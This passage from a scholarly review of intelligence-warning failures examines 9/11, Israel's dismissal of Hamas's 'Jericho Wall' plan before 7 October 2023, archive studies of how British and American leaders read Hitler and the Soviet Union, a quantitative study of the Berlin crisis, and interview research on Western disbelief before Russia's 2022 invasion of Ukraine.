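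Zegart's account explains well why tactical clues were lost, without assuming that anyone was foolish or biased. The count of 23 missed chances to stop the plot is less convincing. Many look like chances only to someone who already knows the plot, and taking one might not have stopped it.

Politics limited the larger responses to al-Qaeda. Its camps were in Afghanistan, and the 9/11 Commission reported that officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations had regarded invading that country as practically inconceivable. But the government also failed to take easy precautions. The Federal Aviation Administration's no-fly list contained 12 suspected terrorists, while a State Department watchlist had more than 60,000 names. Agencies' failure to share or use each other's files can explain that gap, but fear of starting a war can't.

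### Hamas before 7 October 2023

From the end of 2020, Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza held a yearly exercise called Strong Pillar, in which fighters stormed mock Israeli positions and practised taking captives. Hamas publicised these exercises. All Israel News' *Senior IDF officer reportedly dismissed warnings about Hamas invasion as 'fantasy'* shows a frame from a video Hamas posted on 12 September 2023, less than four weeks before the attack of 7 October. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, told a rally in December 2022 that his people would come at Israel in a "roaring flood" of rockets and soldiers. Hamas named the attack Al-Aqsa Flood. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

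Israel had become worse at following such public material. According to Hanauer and Connell, the army closed the unit that monitored Arabic-language social media in December 2021. But Israeli officers also had a much more specific Hamas plan, which the army code-named "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on testimony to a military review panel, dates the first outline to 2018 and the detailed version to May 2022. The detailed version, about 40 pages long, called for an attack on a sabbath or Jewish holiday, with drones knocking out cameras and communications before fighters moved on villages and bases. The attack on 7 October, which was both a Saturday and a holiday, followed the plan closely.

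In a July 2022 briefing, the army's Gaza Division called the plan the gravest threat that Israeli forces faced in defending the country. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that Yaron Finkelman, then a brigadier general in the General Staff, ordered preparations that month for a war based on the plan, but nobody carried them out. Most senior officers called the plan "aspirational", meaning that it showed what Hamas would like to be able to do one day. It went far beyond the worst case that Southern Command, the regional headquarters, had prepared for. Zitun puts that worst case at about 70 infiltrators in two places, whereas around 5,000 came in the actual attack. In a November 2022 document of roughly 60 pages, Southern Command gave one page to a large overland assault, which it called a "raid".

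There was some reason to doubt that Hamas would go through with the plan. According to Ynet, Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who drew it up, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. Sinwar and the military commander Mohammed Deif removed him from his post. Israeli officers who reasoned that an attack would be ruinous for Hamas agreed with Saad, but they were wrong about who in Hamas would decide.

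In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, reported that battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli communities. Press accounts call her V., though the Jerusalem Post calls her W. She wrote that this was "preparation for the real thing", and a lieutenant colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, published in October 2026, identifies him as Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer. When she warned again at the end of September, he decided to discuss it after the festival of Sukkot, and Hamas attacked the day after the festival ended.

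Border sentries, most of them young women doing military service, also gave warnings. They saw men approaching the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly, and a commander threatened one sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about it. Jones and Pinfold think that sexism and rank may have played a part but caution against overemphasizing them, since officers had also dismissed the plan itself. Shin Bet had a credible human source who predicted an attack, but its managers kept his report to themselves, reasoning that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence". They held back a strategic warning while they waited for a tactical one.

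An earlier alarm may have made this worse. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army raised its alert level around Passover 2023 after a warning of a Hamas attack, but no attack came, and the lieutenant colonel may have concluded that he should be skeptical of later warnings. If so, the case closely resembles May 1973. But Ynet reports that Hamas came close to launching the plan around Passover and Independence Day in both 2022 and 2023, and that Israeli intelligence did not detect this at the time. The two accounts are compatible only if the 2023 alert responded to some vaguer warning. Accounts also differ on why Hamas delayed. According to some reports, Hamas saw Israeli forces moving and feared informers, which would make this an example of the warning paradox. According to Zitun, Hamas wanted its elite force to be better prepared.

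### The devil's advocate and the last night

The office for contrary opinions that Israel created after 1973 had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists by 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the office's head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, including twice in letters to senior military and political decision-makers. Hanauer and Connell add that he briefed the head of Military Intelligence on 27 September. The army did not change its deployment in response.

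His warning gave no date or method, as far as anyone has reported, and did not describe a mass invasion. His dissent was also easy to dismiss, as Betts had warned, because disagreeing was his job. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded anyone. The army had also set up separate "red teams" to re-examine the belief that Hamas was deterred. According to Ynet, they reported at the end of September that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. This largely confirmed the prevailing view, so commanders who wanted reassurance could find it in the red teams' report.

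Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* describes a model that the army and Shin Bet had also built to give early warning of a raid. They assumed that the elite fighters would first go down into tunnels near the border, where their mobile phones would lose signal. On the night before the attack, an officer who asked about the phones learned that they were still in range. Hamas fighters had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but they had also done this during earlier exercises, so senior officers decided that it was probably another drill. Finkelman, by then in charge of Southern Command, accepted that explanation at 3 a.m. on 7 October, although Zitun notes that he had said in 2022 that Hamas could achieve surprise by disguising an attack as a drill.

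The alarm therefore depended on one guess about how an attack would begin. The phones were still in range, which was only weak evidence that no attack was coming, but the officers gave it a lot of weight.

### What Israeli inquiries still dispute

The army's first investigations, published in early 2025, concluded that nobody had seen any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". V.'s reports contradict this, and Zitun's summary of those investigations mentions at least ten warning signs in the two preceding years. Later that year, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the investigations and disagreed with them. JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* quotes the official summary, which states that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". According to All Israel News, the panel also found that nobody had monitored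 the plan in an orderly way after August 2022.

The strongest organisational evidence is that some senior officers lacked basic information about Jericho Wall. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff on 7 October, says he first heard of the plan after the war had begun, although he had previously headed both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know that its core dated from 2018. A plan that an enemy keeps improving for years is harder to dismiss as unrealistic, and Ynet's sources think Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its officers had known that Hamas had been developing this one for five or six years.

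Whether the plan reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu remains disputed. Jones and Pinfold wrote in 2025 that no evidence had emerged that political leaders knew of it. Ynet has since reported that information about the plan came to Netanyahu's attention in 2018. In February 2026 he published a 55-page reply to the state comptroller, the government's auditor. He accepted no responsibility in it, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu denies responsibility for October 7 failures*. Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovitch (2026) write in a Hebrew investigation of that reply that he did receive the plan. They add that the Mossad had judged that Hamas was not deterred, so the false belief that it was deterred was less widespread than many accounts suggest.

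Politics shaped how the army read the plan, whether or not he saw it. Successive governments had let Qatari money into Gaza and given Gazans permits to work in Israel, expecting economic benefits to keep Hamas quiet. Evidence that Hamas was preparing for war was also evidence that this policy was failing. Jones and Pinfold argue that the intelligence agencies deferred to the assumptions and priorities of the prime minister's office. Stein (2024) likewise adds leaders' worldviews and political priorities to the usual psychological and organisational explanations.

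The effect of leaders' priorities is easier to document than officers' deference to politicians. Israel's leaders ranked Iran, Hezbollah (the Lebanese militia) and the West Bank above Gaza, and in 2021 Unit 8200 cut its Gaza staff and stopped collecting intelligence there at night and at weekends. Many officers shared the politicians' belief that Hamas wanted calm, but they may have reached it independently. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) instead blames political leaders for their long-standing failure to adopt an official national security concept, without which they could hardly challenge the army's thinking.

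Further investigation may clarify some of this. The army appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to lead a panel on the handling of Jericho Wall. In July 2026 he described how reliance on technology had caused the intelligence failure, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). The panel's mandate excludes politicians. On 25 November 2026 a bill for a state commission of inquiry passed its first vote in parliament by 65 to 50. It needs three more readings to become law, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

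### What single cases can show

Documents and testimony from a single case can show how a warning failed, including which officer received it and what he replied. They can also rule out explanations that are too simple. A direct line from junior analysts to top leaders might have helped in 1973 and 2023, but in 2001 the president had already received the warning. Appointing an official dissenter was a sensible response to the failure of 1973, but in 2023 the dissenter's correct warning led to no action.

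Single cases cannot show how often warnings fail, especially when historians pick them because an attack followed. No invasion followed the Strong Pillar exercises of 2020, 2021 and 2022, so an officer who had predicted one after each exercise would have been wrong three times before being right. Israelis who believed Sadat in 1971 were also wrong. Zeira and Amidror may have followed a bad rule, or a reasonable one that failed when an attack came, and their cases alone cannot show which.

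## Archive studies of which signals leaders believed

Historians of surprise attacks usually start from the failure and work backwards. Researchers using government archives can instead follow how a group of officials judged an adversary year by year, including in periods that ended without an attack. They can also compare officials who disagreed about the same evidence.

Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, studied how governments judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain and Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration and the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration and the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1988. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials to find out what evidence each government used to decide whether its adversary was determined to expand, ready to take gains only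 if they came easily, or content with what it had.

### Three explanations of how observers judge intentions

Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations, including the behaviour thesis and the capabilities thesis. The behaviour thesis applies the theory of costly signals, so observers would judge a state's aims by actions such as invading a weaker country, leaving a binding international institution or signing a verifiable arms treaty. According to the capabilities thesis, observers infer aims from military strength, so they would see a build-up as hostile and a reduction as reassuring.

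Her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that people in different positions treat different things as evidence. Leaders notice signals that fit their expectations and their theories of how states behave. They also give extra weight to vivid (concrete and emotionally involving) information, especially their impressions of foreign leaders they have met. Intelligence agencies put most of their effort into tracking weapons, so they tend to infer intentions from weapons.

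For each case she checked whether officials changed their minds when the evidence in question changed, then looked at the reasons they gave. Two of the cases should have favoured the rival explanations. Germany rearmed so fast in the 1930s that its capabilities should have dominated British thinking, and Gorbachev conceded so much that his behaviour should have convinced everyone in Washington. Both explanations did worse than expected in these cases.

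The selective attention thesis did better, but its test was easier because it predicts that leaders will disagree, and many patterns of disagreement fit that prediction. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that the thesis cannot predict when someone will change their mind, only who is likely to do so sooner given their initial beliefs.

### Britain and Hitler, 1933–1939

On 26 April 1933, less than three months after Hitler became chancellor, Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, sent London a long dispatch about what Hitler would do with his power. Rumbold treated *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's autobiography and manifesto, as a guide to policy. He reported that Hitler thought Germany could recover its lost provinces only by force, needed more territory in Europe, and should look for it in Russia and the Baltic states. He added that Hitler wanted to take on Germany's enemies one at a time. The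 dispatch opens *The German Danger* (1936), the British Cabinet's collection of embassy reports.

Rumbold explained why the book was more credible than the chancellor's speeches. Hitler had written it in 1925, when he was so far from power that he could be candid, and Rumbold guessed that he would now gladly suppress every copy. As chancellor, Hitler needed other countries to stay calm until Germany was strong. Rumbold therefore expected him to repeat his "protestations of peaceful intent" and thought it would be a mistake to rely on them. He said it was unclear how far Hitler would carry out his "fantastic proposals" and that saner counsels might prevail, but he noted that the campaign against the Jews was already following the programme.

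Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, came to a similar conclusion. In April 1934 he urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves", starting with the official ones, who he said were giving more specific warnings than Britain had received before 1914. He cited Hitler's writings and the daily stream of German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. He turned out to be right, though Yarhi-Milo points out that he had distrusted Germany more than most of his colleagues from the start. Her theory fits his reading of the evidence as well as it fits the readings of people who were wrong.

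In November 1933 Rumbold's successor, Sir Eric Phipps, wrote that if Britain regarded Hitler solely as the author of *Mein Kampf*, it would logically have to adopt a policy of preventive war. He found that policy unacceptable and took this as a reason to doubt that Hitler meant what he had written, although Britain could have prepared for the threat without starting a war. Phipps suggested binding Hitler with a signed agreement, which he might honour through "some odd kink in his mental make-up". Phipps also had sensible grounds for doubt, since Hitler had written the book in prison a decade earlier and politicians do change. But he noted that Hitler had not changed his position on the Jews or Austria.

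When Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, circulated the collection in January 1936, he noted that most of the reports had already gone to the Cabinet. He wrote that, read together, they gave clear evidence of the "steady and undeviating development" of German policy along lines laid down in advance. He recommended faster rearmament and suggested exploring whether Britain could still reach some accommodation with Hitler, though he did not expect this to be easy.

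Two months later German troops entered the Rhineland, a part of Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. Eden and Vansittart concluded that Germany could no longer be trusted to keep its treaties. Neville Chamberlain, then a Cabinet minister, still thought Germany's aims were limited. He kept this view as prime minister when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. He told ministers that seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia could not be in accordance with Hitler's policy, which was to bring Germans into the Reich and leave other nationalities out.

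When Chamberlain said this, he took Hitler's stated doctrine of racial unity so seriously that he treated it as a limit on what Hitler would do. But he discounted Hitler's statements about conquering land in the east, which Rumbold had reported five years earlier.

Nevile Henderson, who became ambassador to Berlin in 1937, reinforced this confidence. In July of that year he wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it went back on the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the size of the German fleet. He was in effect using the agreement as an early warning indicator, and meanwhile thought that "we have got to trust her". Germany renounced the agreement only in April 1939, about six weeks after its troops marched into Prague.

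In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. After the first of their three meetings that month, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed hard and ruthless, but also "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler. Other ministers gave more weight to Hitler's record of broken promises. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, had shared Chamberlain's view in the spring but changed his mind during the crisis because Hitler was dictating terms as if he had already won a war.

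That November MI5, the domestic security service, compiled a report from German sources to show that concessions had encouraged Hitler. According to The National Archives' *A warning from MI5 about the Nazis*, the report said that Hitler had called Chamberlain an arsehole and joked about his "umbrella-pacifism". Halifax underlined the insult and probably showed it to Chamberlain, on whom it made quite an impression. The sources may have invented it to provoke Britain into a tougher policy. Yarhi-Milo thinks leaders notice vivid evidence of this kind, but the insult did not change Chamberlain's mind. Over the winter, intelligence reports that Hitler was considering an attack in the west alarmed most of the Cabinet, but Chamberlain preferred Henderson's reassurances. On 9 March 1939 Henderson was still writing that Hitler, as an individual, was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign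 statesman.

Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia six days later. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he could not do business with a man who had "thrown all of his assurances to the wind", and he told the Cabinet that no assurance from the Nazi leaders could be relied on. Yarhi-Milo attributes the change partly to the invasion and partly to Chamberlain's humiliation that Hitler had broken promises made to him personally. Because both happened on the same day, it is impossible to tell from the documents how much each contributed.

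Halifax gave a simpler explanation at the time, which was that Germany had for the first time used its shock tactics to dominate people who were not Germans. Hitler would have moved into the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland whether he wanted only to unite Germans or to dominate Europe, so those moves, though bold, were poor evidence of which he wanted. Chamberlain therefore had some excuse for how he read Hitler's actions before 1939, but less for how he read his words. Hitler would have given him private assurances in either case, so they should hardly have changed his estimate, whereas the passages on Russia and the Baltic states were real evidence that Hitler wanted to dominate Europe.

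### Carter, Reagan and the Soviet Union

The three main foreign policymakers in the Carter administration saw the same Soviet actions and drew different conclusions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was the most suspicious from the start, and by early 1979 he was convinced that Soviet interventions in Africa and elsewhere were part of a grand design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was merely taking opportunities as they arose, and President Carter wavered between the two views. None of them cited the large Soviet military build-up as evidence of Soviet aims, although it would have helped Brzezinski's case. When he sent Carter a table in February 1978 that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, he left out military capabilities.

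Carter said the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his time in office. Vance did not change his mind, and called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and come home believing they had developed a better sense of each other "as leaders and as men". He took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion, that the Afghan government had asked for troops, as an insult to his intelligence. Like Chamberlain, he changed his view when a large military action coincided with what he felt was a personal betrayal.

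Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, announced peaceful intentions. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and still thought it expansionist until 1987, but by the summer of 1988 he considered the Cold War over. He was responding partly to actions that required Soviet sacrifices, including a treaty that made the Soviet Union give up more medium-range missiles than the United States and the start of its withdrawal from Afghanistan. But he also repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. He was impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, although granting them required little sacrifice from Moscow. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, similarly believed the Soviet foreign minister's private assurance in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a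 year.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, was never persuaded. He agreed that Gorbachev had accepted exactly the missile treaty Reagan wanted, but insisted that neither this nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. He had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz had, which may be part of the reason. Possibly, too, no Soviet action would have convinced him while Gorbachev remained a communist.

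American intelligence agencies were slow to accept that Gorbachev meant what he said. In their joint estimates from 1985 to 1987, they treated his arms-control proposals as propaganda and his friendlier policy as a way to gain time while the Soviet economy recovered. They revised their view of Soviet aims only in mid-1989, a year after Reagan and Shultz did. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they published an estimate that still described the Soviet bloc's intentions as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

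This resembles the way Israeli analysts explained each Egyptian preparation as an exercise in 1973. If analysts can always explain a concession as a trick or a result of economic weakness, no concession counts as evidence of good faith. The agencies had a better argument in December 1988, when Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. The announcement alone did not change the military balance, so they waited until the Soviet Union had begun the withdrawals before revising their assessment of it. Waiting in this way makes analysts slower to recognise a sincere reformer but harder to fool with a false promise of peace.

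### Why agencies counted weapons

In the Carter years, American agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was expansionist or merely opportunistic, but they all based their arguments on its military strength. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected Moscow to behave more aggressively. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to what intelligence services could measure. They could photograph and count bases and missiles, track the numbers for years, and present them to a president in a form that looked scientific, but they had no comparable method for judging what a leader wanted.

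The method was also partly circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate how many weapons the Soviet Union would build, then used those estimates as evidence of its intentions. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, and these errors contributed to their exaggerated view of Soviet hostility.

In the 1930s the British Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, assumed that Germany would not risk war until its forces were ready, so they judged Hitler's intentions by German production rates. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin came much closer that November, when he named the autumn of 1939. Israeli intelligence made a similar assumption before the 1973 war, expecting Egypt to wait for better aircraft. The British evidence supports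 Yarhi-Milo's theory less strongly than the American evidence does, though, because judging Germany's political aims was officially the Foreign Office's job.

Leaders and agencies did little to correct each other's mistakes. Brzezinski complained that intelligence assessments were little help in working out Soviet intentions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said he had to allow that the president might understand Brezhnev better, since Carter had met him and Turner had not. This was a risky reason to defer, since Chamberlain had misjudged Hitler despite meeting him.

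Yarhi-Milo does not ask whether the assessments were correct, because that would require establishing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be. Her study therefore cannot show that personal impressions are a worse guide than weapons counts. Trusting personal impressions misled Chamberlain badly, but it helped Reagan see a real change that his agencies missed. The observers she studied all governed Western democracies, the only states with sufficiently open archives. Officials may also record the reasons they expect to persuade colleagues, which aren't always their own.

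### Threats over Berlin, 1958–1963

Yarhi-Milo studied only three cases and a few leading figures in each, so she could describe how officials reasoned but not measure how much each kind of signal mattered. Katagiri and Min (2018) tried to measure this for the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*. West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied, lay deep inside communist East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave, a threat he later withdrew. He issued another ultimatum in June 1961, and the East Germans began building the Berlin Wall that August.

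Katagiri and Min assembled more than 18,000 documents. For public statements they used 10,715 translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases, and for private statements 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables reporting what Soviet officials had told American diplomats. Another 3,726 White House documents recorded how the president's staff interpreted Soviet signals. Katagiri and Min also searched the New York Times for hostile actions and found 91. In 81 of them, soldiers stopped or detained military convoys.

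Katagiri and Min divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified some 1,900 of them by hand, by whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on these to identify the words typical of such passages, and used it to classify the remaining 35,000. They then tested whether White House documents expressing alarm became more common in weeks with more threats or hostile actions, after allowing for how common they had been in the previous seven weeks.

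They concluded in the published paper that actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public statements. The estimates in the table come from their April 2018 draft and differ from the published figures, but the order is the same. The table covers statements by senior Soviet officials only, and each range spans the estimates from versions of the model with and without controls for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

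| One additional signal | Extra alarmed White House documents in the long run | Change relative to the weekly average of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 0.29–0.37 | 12–15% |
| Private threat | 0.13–0.21 | 5–8% |
| Public threat | 0.04–0.07 | 2–3% |

All of these effects are small. On these figures, it took about three hostile actions, or five to eight private threats, to produce one more alarmed document. The ranking of the effects also contradicts the theory of tied hands, which predicts that a public threat should be more credible than a private one.

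Katagiri and Min attribute the result to noise. A government speaking in public addresses its own citizens, its allies and its enemies at once, so its statements vary more and readers have trouble telling which ones are meant for them. The volume of statements was also overwhelming, and Berlin was one of many issues. The US National Security Council explicitly discussed Berlin or Germany in only 13 of the 172 meetings it held between 1958 and Kennedy's death in November 1963. If this explanation is right, an open announcement can go unheeded even if nobody has judged it insincere.

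The finding about actions is firmer than the finding about private and public words. In the draft, the estimate for public threats by senior officials is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as that of private ones. Some of the private effect may also come from staff forwarding threats without necessarily believing them. One White House document that Katagiri and Min give as an example of alarm mostly relays what Khrushchev had said in a private conversation. The distinction may matter less in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023), a qualitative thesis on that crisis, found that public and private signals differed little, although private ones were sometimes meaningful.

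## Interview studies of the disbelief before Russia's 2022 invasion

Most governments keep their files closed for decades, so researchers studying how officials judged Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 rely mainly on interviews. Unlike the older cases, this one allows a comparison between governments with similar information. All thirty members of NATO, the Western military alliance, could read the same Russian statements, and the United States and Britain gave them much of the same intelligence, but some expected a full-scale invasion and others didn't.

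Researchers at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch institute, tried to explain the disbelief before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Their study, *Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025), draws on 44 interviews with senior officials at NATO headquarters and in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The officials had worked for presidents, prime ministers or NATO's secretary-general, in defence and foreign ministries, or in embassies in Russia and Ukraine.

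### What Russia said, did and denied

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and then intervened militarily in eastern Ukraine. In April 2021 it massed troops along the Ukrainian border, then withdrew some but left more than 80,000 in place. On 12 July President Vladimir Putin published an essay on the "historical unity" of Russians and Ukrainians. He argued that they were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia.

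Western analysts generally paid the essay little attention at first. Beatrice Heuser, a historian who wrote the preface to the Hague study, names Sir Alex Younger, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, among the few who immediately read it as announcing a major escalation. She suggests that others missed this because people in the West are amused by politicians who dabble in history.

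The troops began gathering again in the autumn. After a large exercise with Belarus in September, Russian units left equipment, communication centres and personnel near Ukraine. Ukraine counted about 100,000 Russian soldiers near its border in mid-November and 127,000, including air and sea forces, in January. On 15 December Russia presented the United States and NATO with draft treaties that would have barred former Soviet states from joining NATO, cut Western deployments back to their 1997 level and removed American nuclear weapons from Europe. NATO and the United States formally rejected the drafts on 26 January 2022. A few days later, American officials disclosed that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the front.

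Meanwhile Putin denied that he planned to invade, both to President Joe Biden in early December and to Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, at the end of January. In February President Emmanuel Macron of France said Putin had told him that he would not initiate an escalation.

Russia had therefore announced its aim of controlling Ukraine but denied that it planned to invade. This makes the case harder than that of Sadat, who had spoken openly of battle. To foresee the invasion, observers had to take Putin's essay seriously and disbelieve his denials.

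### Differences among the allies

Sweijs and colleagues compared the allies by coding government documents and officials' public statements from 1 January to 17 February 2022. They recorded whether each government thought a full-scale invasion likely, whether it described Russia as a threat to its own country's survival, and what support it gave or promised Ukraine. They sorted 22 of NATO's 30 members into four groups named after animals.

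| Group | Expected a full-scale invasion | Saw Russia as an existential threat | Gave military aid | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | No | No | No | Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain, Türkiye |
| Deer | Yes | Yes | No | Norway, Romania |
| Buzzards | Yes | No | Yes | Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, United States |
| Wolves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |

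Eight of the ten governments that expected a full-scale invasion gave military aid. None of the twelve others did, apart from very limited support that the Netherlands announced days before the attack. Expecting an invasion therefore seems to have made governments more willing to give aid, although the influence could also run the other way, since a government that does not want to send weapons has a reason to call an invasion unlikely. Norway and Romania expected an invasion but gave no military aid, apparently because they feared an escalation that would endanger them too.

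Several interviewees, like Poland's prime minister at the time, explained the differences by history and geography. They said countries near Russia that had suffered under Soviet rule found an invasion easier to imagine. This fits Poland and the Baltic states well, but Bulgaria, Hungary and Slovakia were Doves even though they had also lived under Soviet domination, and Hungary and Slovakia border Ukraine. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, openly wanted to preserve good relations with Russia. Canada is far from Ukraine but expected an invasion, probably because it shares intelligence with the United States and Britain as a member of the Five Eyes. Access to intelligence and political ties with Moscow probably explain part of what the officials attributed to history.

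The coding also puts governments that expected a limited attack in the same category as those that expected none. Italy's government did not rule out limited aggression, and a senior Dutch foreign ministry official recalled expecting Russia to cut off another slice of the "salami". Such officials recognized that Russia was dangerous but underestimated the scale of the attack.

Governments were divided internally as well. Johnson later recalled that three of four close advisers had thought Putin was bluffing, but Britain sent Ukraine anti-tank weapons. Planners at NATO's military headquarters informally prepared stronger deterrent measures while member states still disagreed about the threat.

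Public statements also don't always show what officials believe. When Annalena Baerbock, the German foreign minister, told parliament that diplomacy was the only solution, she was defending a policy, and a government that hopes to negotiate will seldom announce that it expects the talks to fail. But there is separate evidence that the disbelief in Germany was real. Robert Habeck, the vice-chancellor, later said that the foreign intelligence service had reported the build-up as an exercise.

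### Seven biases and the evidence for them

Sweijs and colleagues listed fourteen biases from the academic literature, searched the interview transcripts for them, and settled on seven that stood out. They do not report how many officials showed each bias, and they leave measuring and ranking the effects to later research. The judgements below about how strong each bias was therefore rest on the kind of testimony they quote.

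The evidence is strongest for mirror imaging, here the assumption that Putin would weigh costs and benefits as a Western leader would. A senior NATO official recalled that when intelligence officers presented the Russian troop numbers, some listeners asked why Putin would invade when it was not in his interest. A memory of what people said at the time is better evidence than a diagnosis made later. French, Dutch and British officials described the same assumption, and American officials acted on it when they warned Putin that an invasion would cost Russia 10% of its GDP. Commentators published similar reasoning, including an article titled "Why Putin Won't Invade Ukraine", which the Atlantic Council published eight days before the attack. Invading was arguably a bad idea for Russia, as the doubters believed, but they were wrong to assume that Putin would agree. Israeli officers made the same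 mistake about Hamas's leaders.

The evidence for the representativeness heuristic, or judging an event by its resemblance to earlier ones, is also fairly good. French officials held a tabletop exercise in early February 2022, and a high-ranking officer recalled that a full-scale invasion was not among the scenarios considered most likely. The experts the officials consulted expected Russia to prefer covert pressure or another limited seizure of territory. Records could confirm this account, so it does not depend entirely on memory. It is less clear that the experts were biased, because Russia's limited operations in Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014 were relevant precedents, and ignoring them would also have been a mistake.

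People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A French officer described colleagues as a generation of counterterrorism and counterinsurgency, for whom a large war in Europe was "not in the mindset". The officer also made a more checkable claim, that French military intelligence was not organised or equipped to understand conventional war. Inexperience may have made the threat harder to imagine, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Americans and Britons of that generation had not experienced such a war in Europe either, and their governments expected one.

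The evidence for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with new information, is weaker. A high-ranking Dutch officer said that people had dismissed the signs "because we did not want it to happen", but few people can reliably tell whether they rejected a conclusion because it was unwelcome or because it seemed improbable. A senior NATO official pointed out that France and Germany had invested heavily in negotiations with Russia, and that accepting the intelligence meant admitting that their strategic assumptions were wrong. Both countries were slow to accept it, but this may also have been because they trusted American intelligence less and Germany depended on Russian gas.

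Groupthink, the suppression of doubts to preserve agreement, has less support. The clearest example comes from Britain, where planners removed military options that they expected a senior general to reject. The general noticed, told them to put everything back, and asked for the scariest option they could find. His response was a good way to correct self-censorship, but the planners had censored themselves about what to do, not about whether Russia would invade. A Dutch foreign ministry official described trying repeatedly, without success, to change colleagues' minds about Russia, which is the opposite of self-censorship. American reluctance to propose military action inside NATO looks more like ordinary alliance diplomacy than groupthink.

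The other two biases have more to do with action than belief. A leader subject to the "poliheuristic" bias rules out any option that would do unacceptable political damage at home before comparing the rest. One French officer recalled that France had so many economic links with Russia that a war seemed "totally insane". The prospect of such damage clearly discouraged sanctions and aid. Sweijs and colleagues conclude that domestic political constraints also kept leaders from fully recognising how likely an invasion was. But the officials they quote on this point talk mostly about the drawbacks of acting, and give little direct evidence that those drawbacks changed what anyone believed.

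Self-deterrence means holding back because of consequences one imagines, whether or not the adversary has threatened them. A senior Dutch defence official remembered a "quite surreal discussion" about whether sniper rifles were offensive or defensive weapons. Officials from several countries described similar worries, so there is good evidence that fear of escalation restrained aid. Showing that the fear was excessive is much harder, because nobody knows how Russia would have reacted to earlier and larger deliveries. The fear also restrained the United States, which believed the invasion was coming.

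Another weakness is that Sweijs and colleagues looked for biases without a separate category for sound reasoning that turned out wrong. They count an official's recollection that the build-up looked like preparation for an annual exercise as evidence for the availability heuristic, although a careful analyst would also compare a build-up with previous ones. The categories also overlap. One French officer's remark that experts thought a large-scale invasion very unlikely serves as evidence for both the poliheuristic bias and the representativeness heuristic.

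### The memory of Iraq

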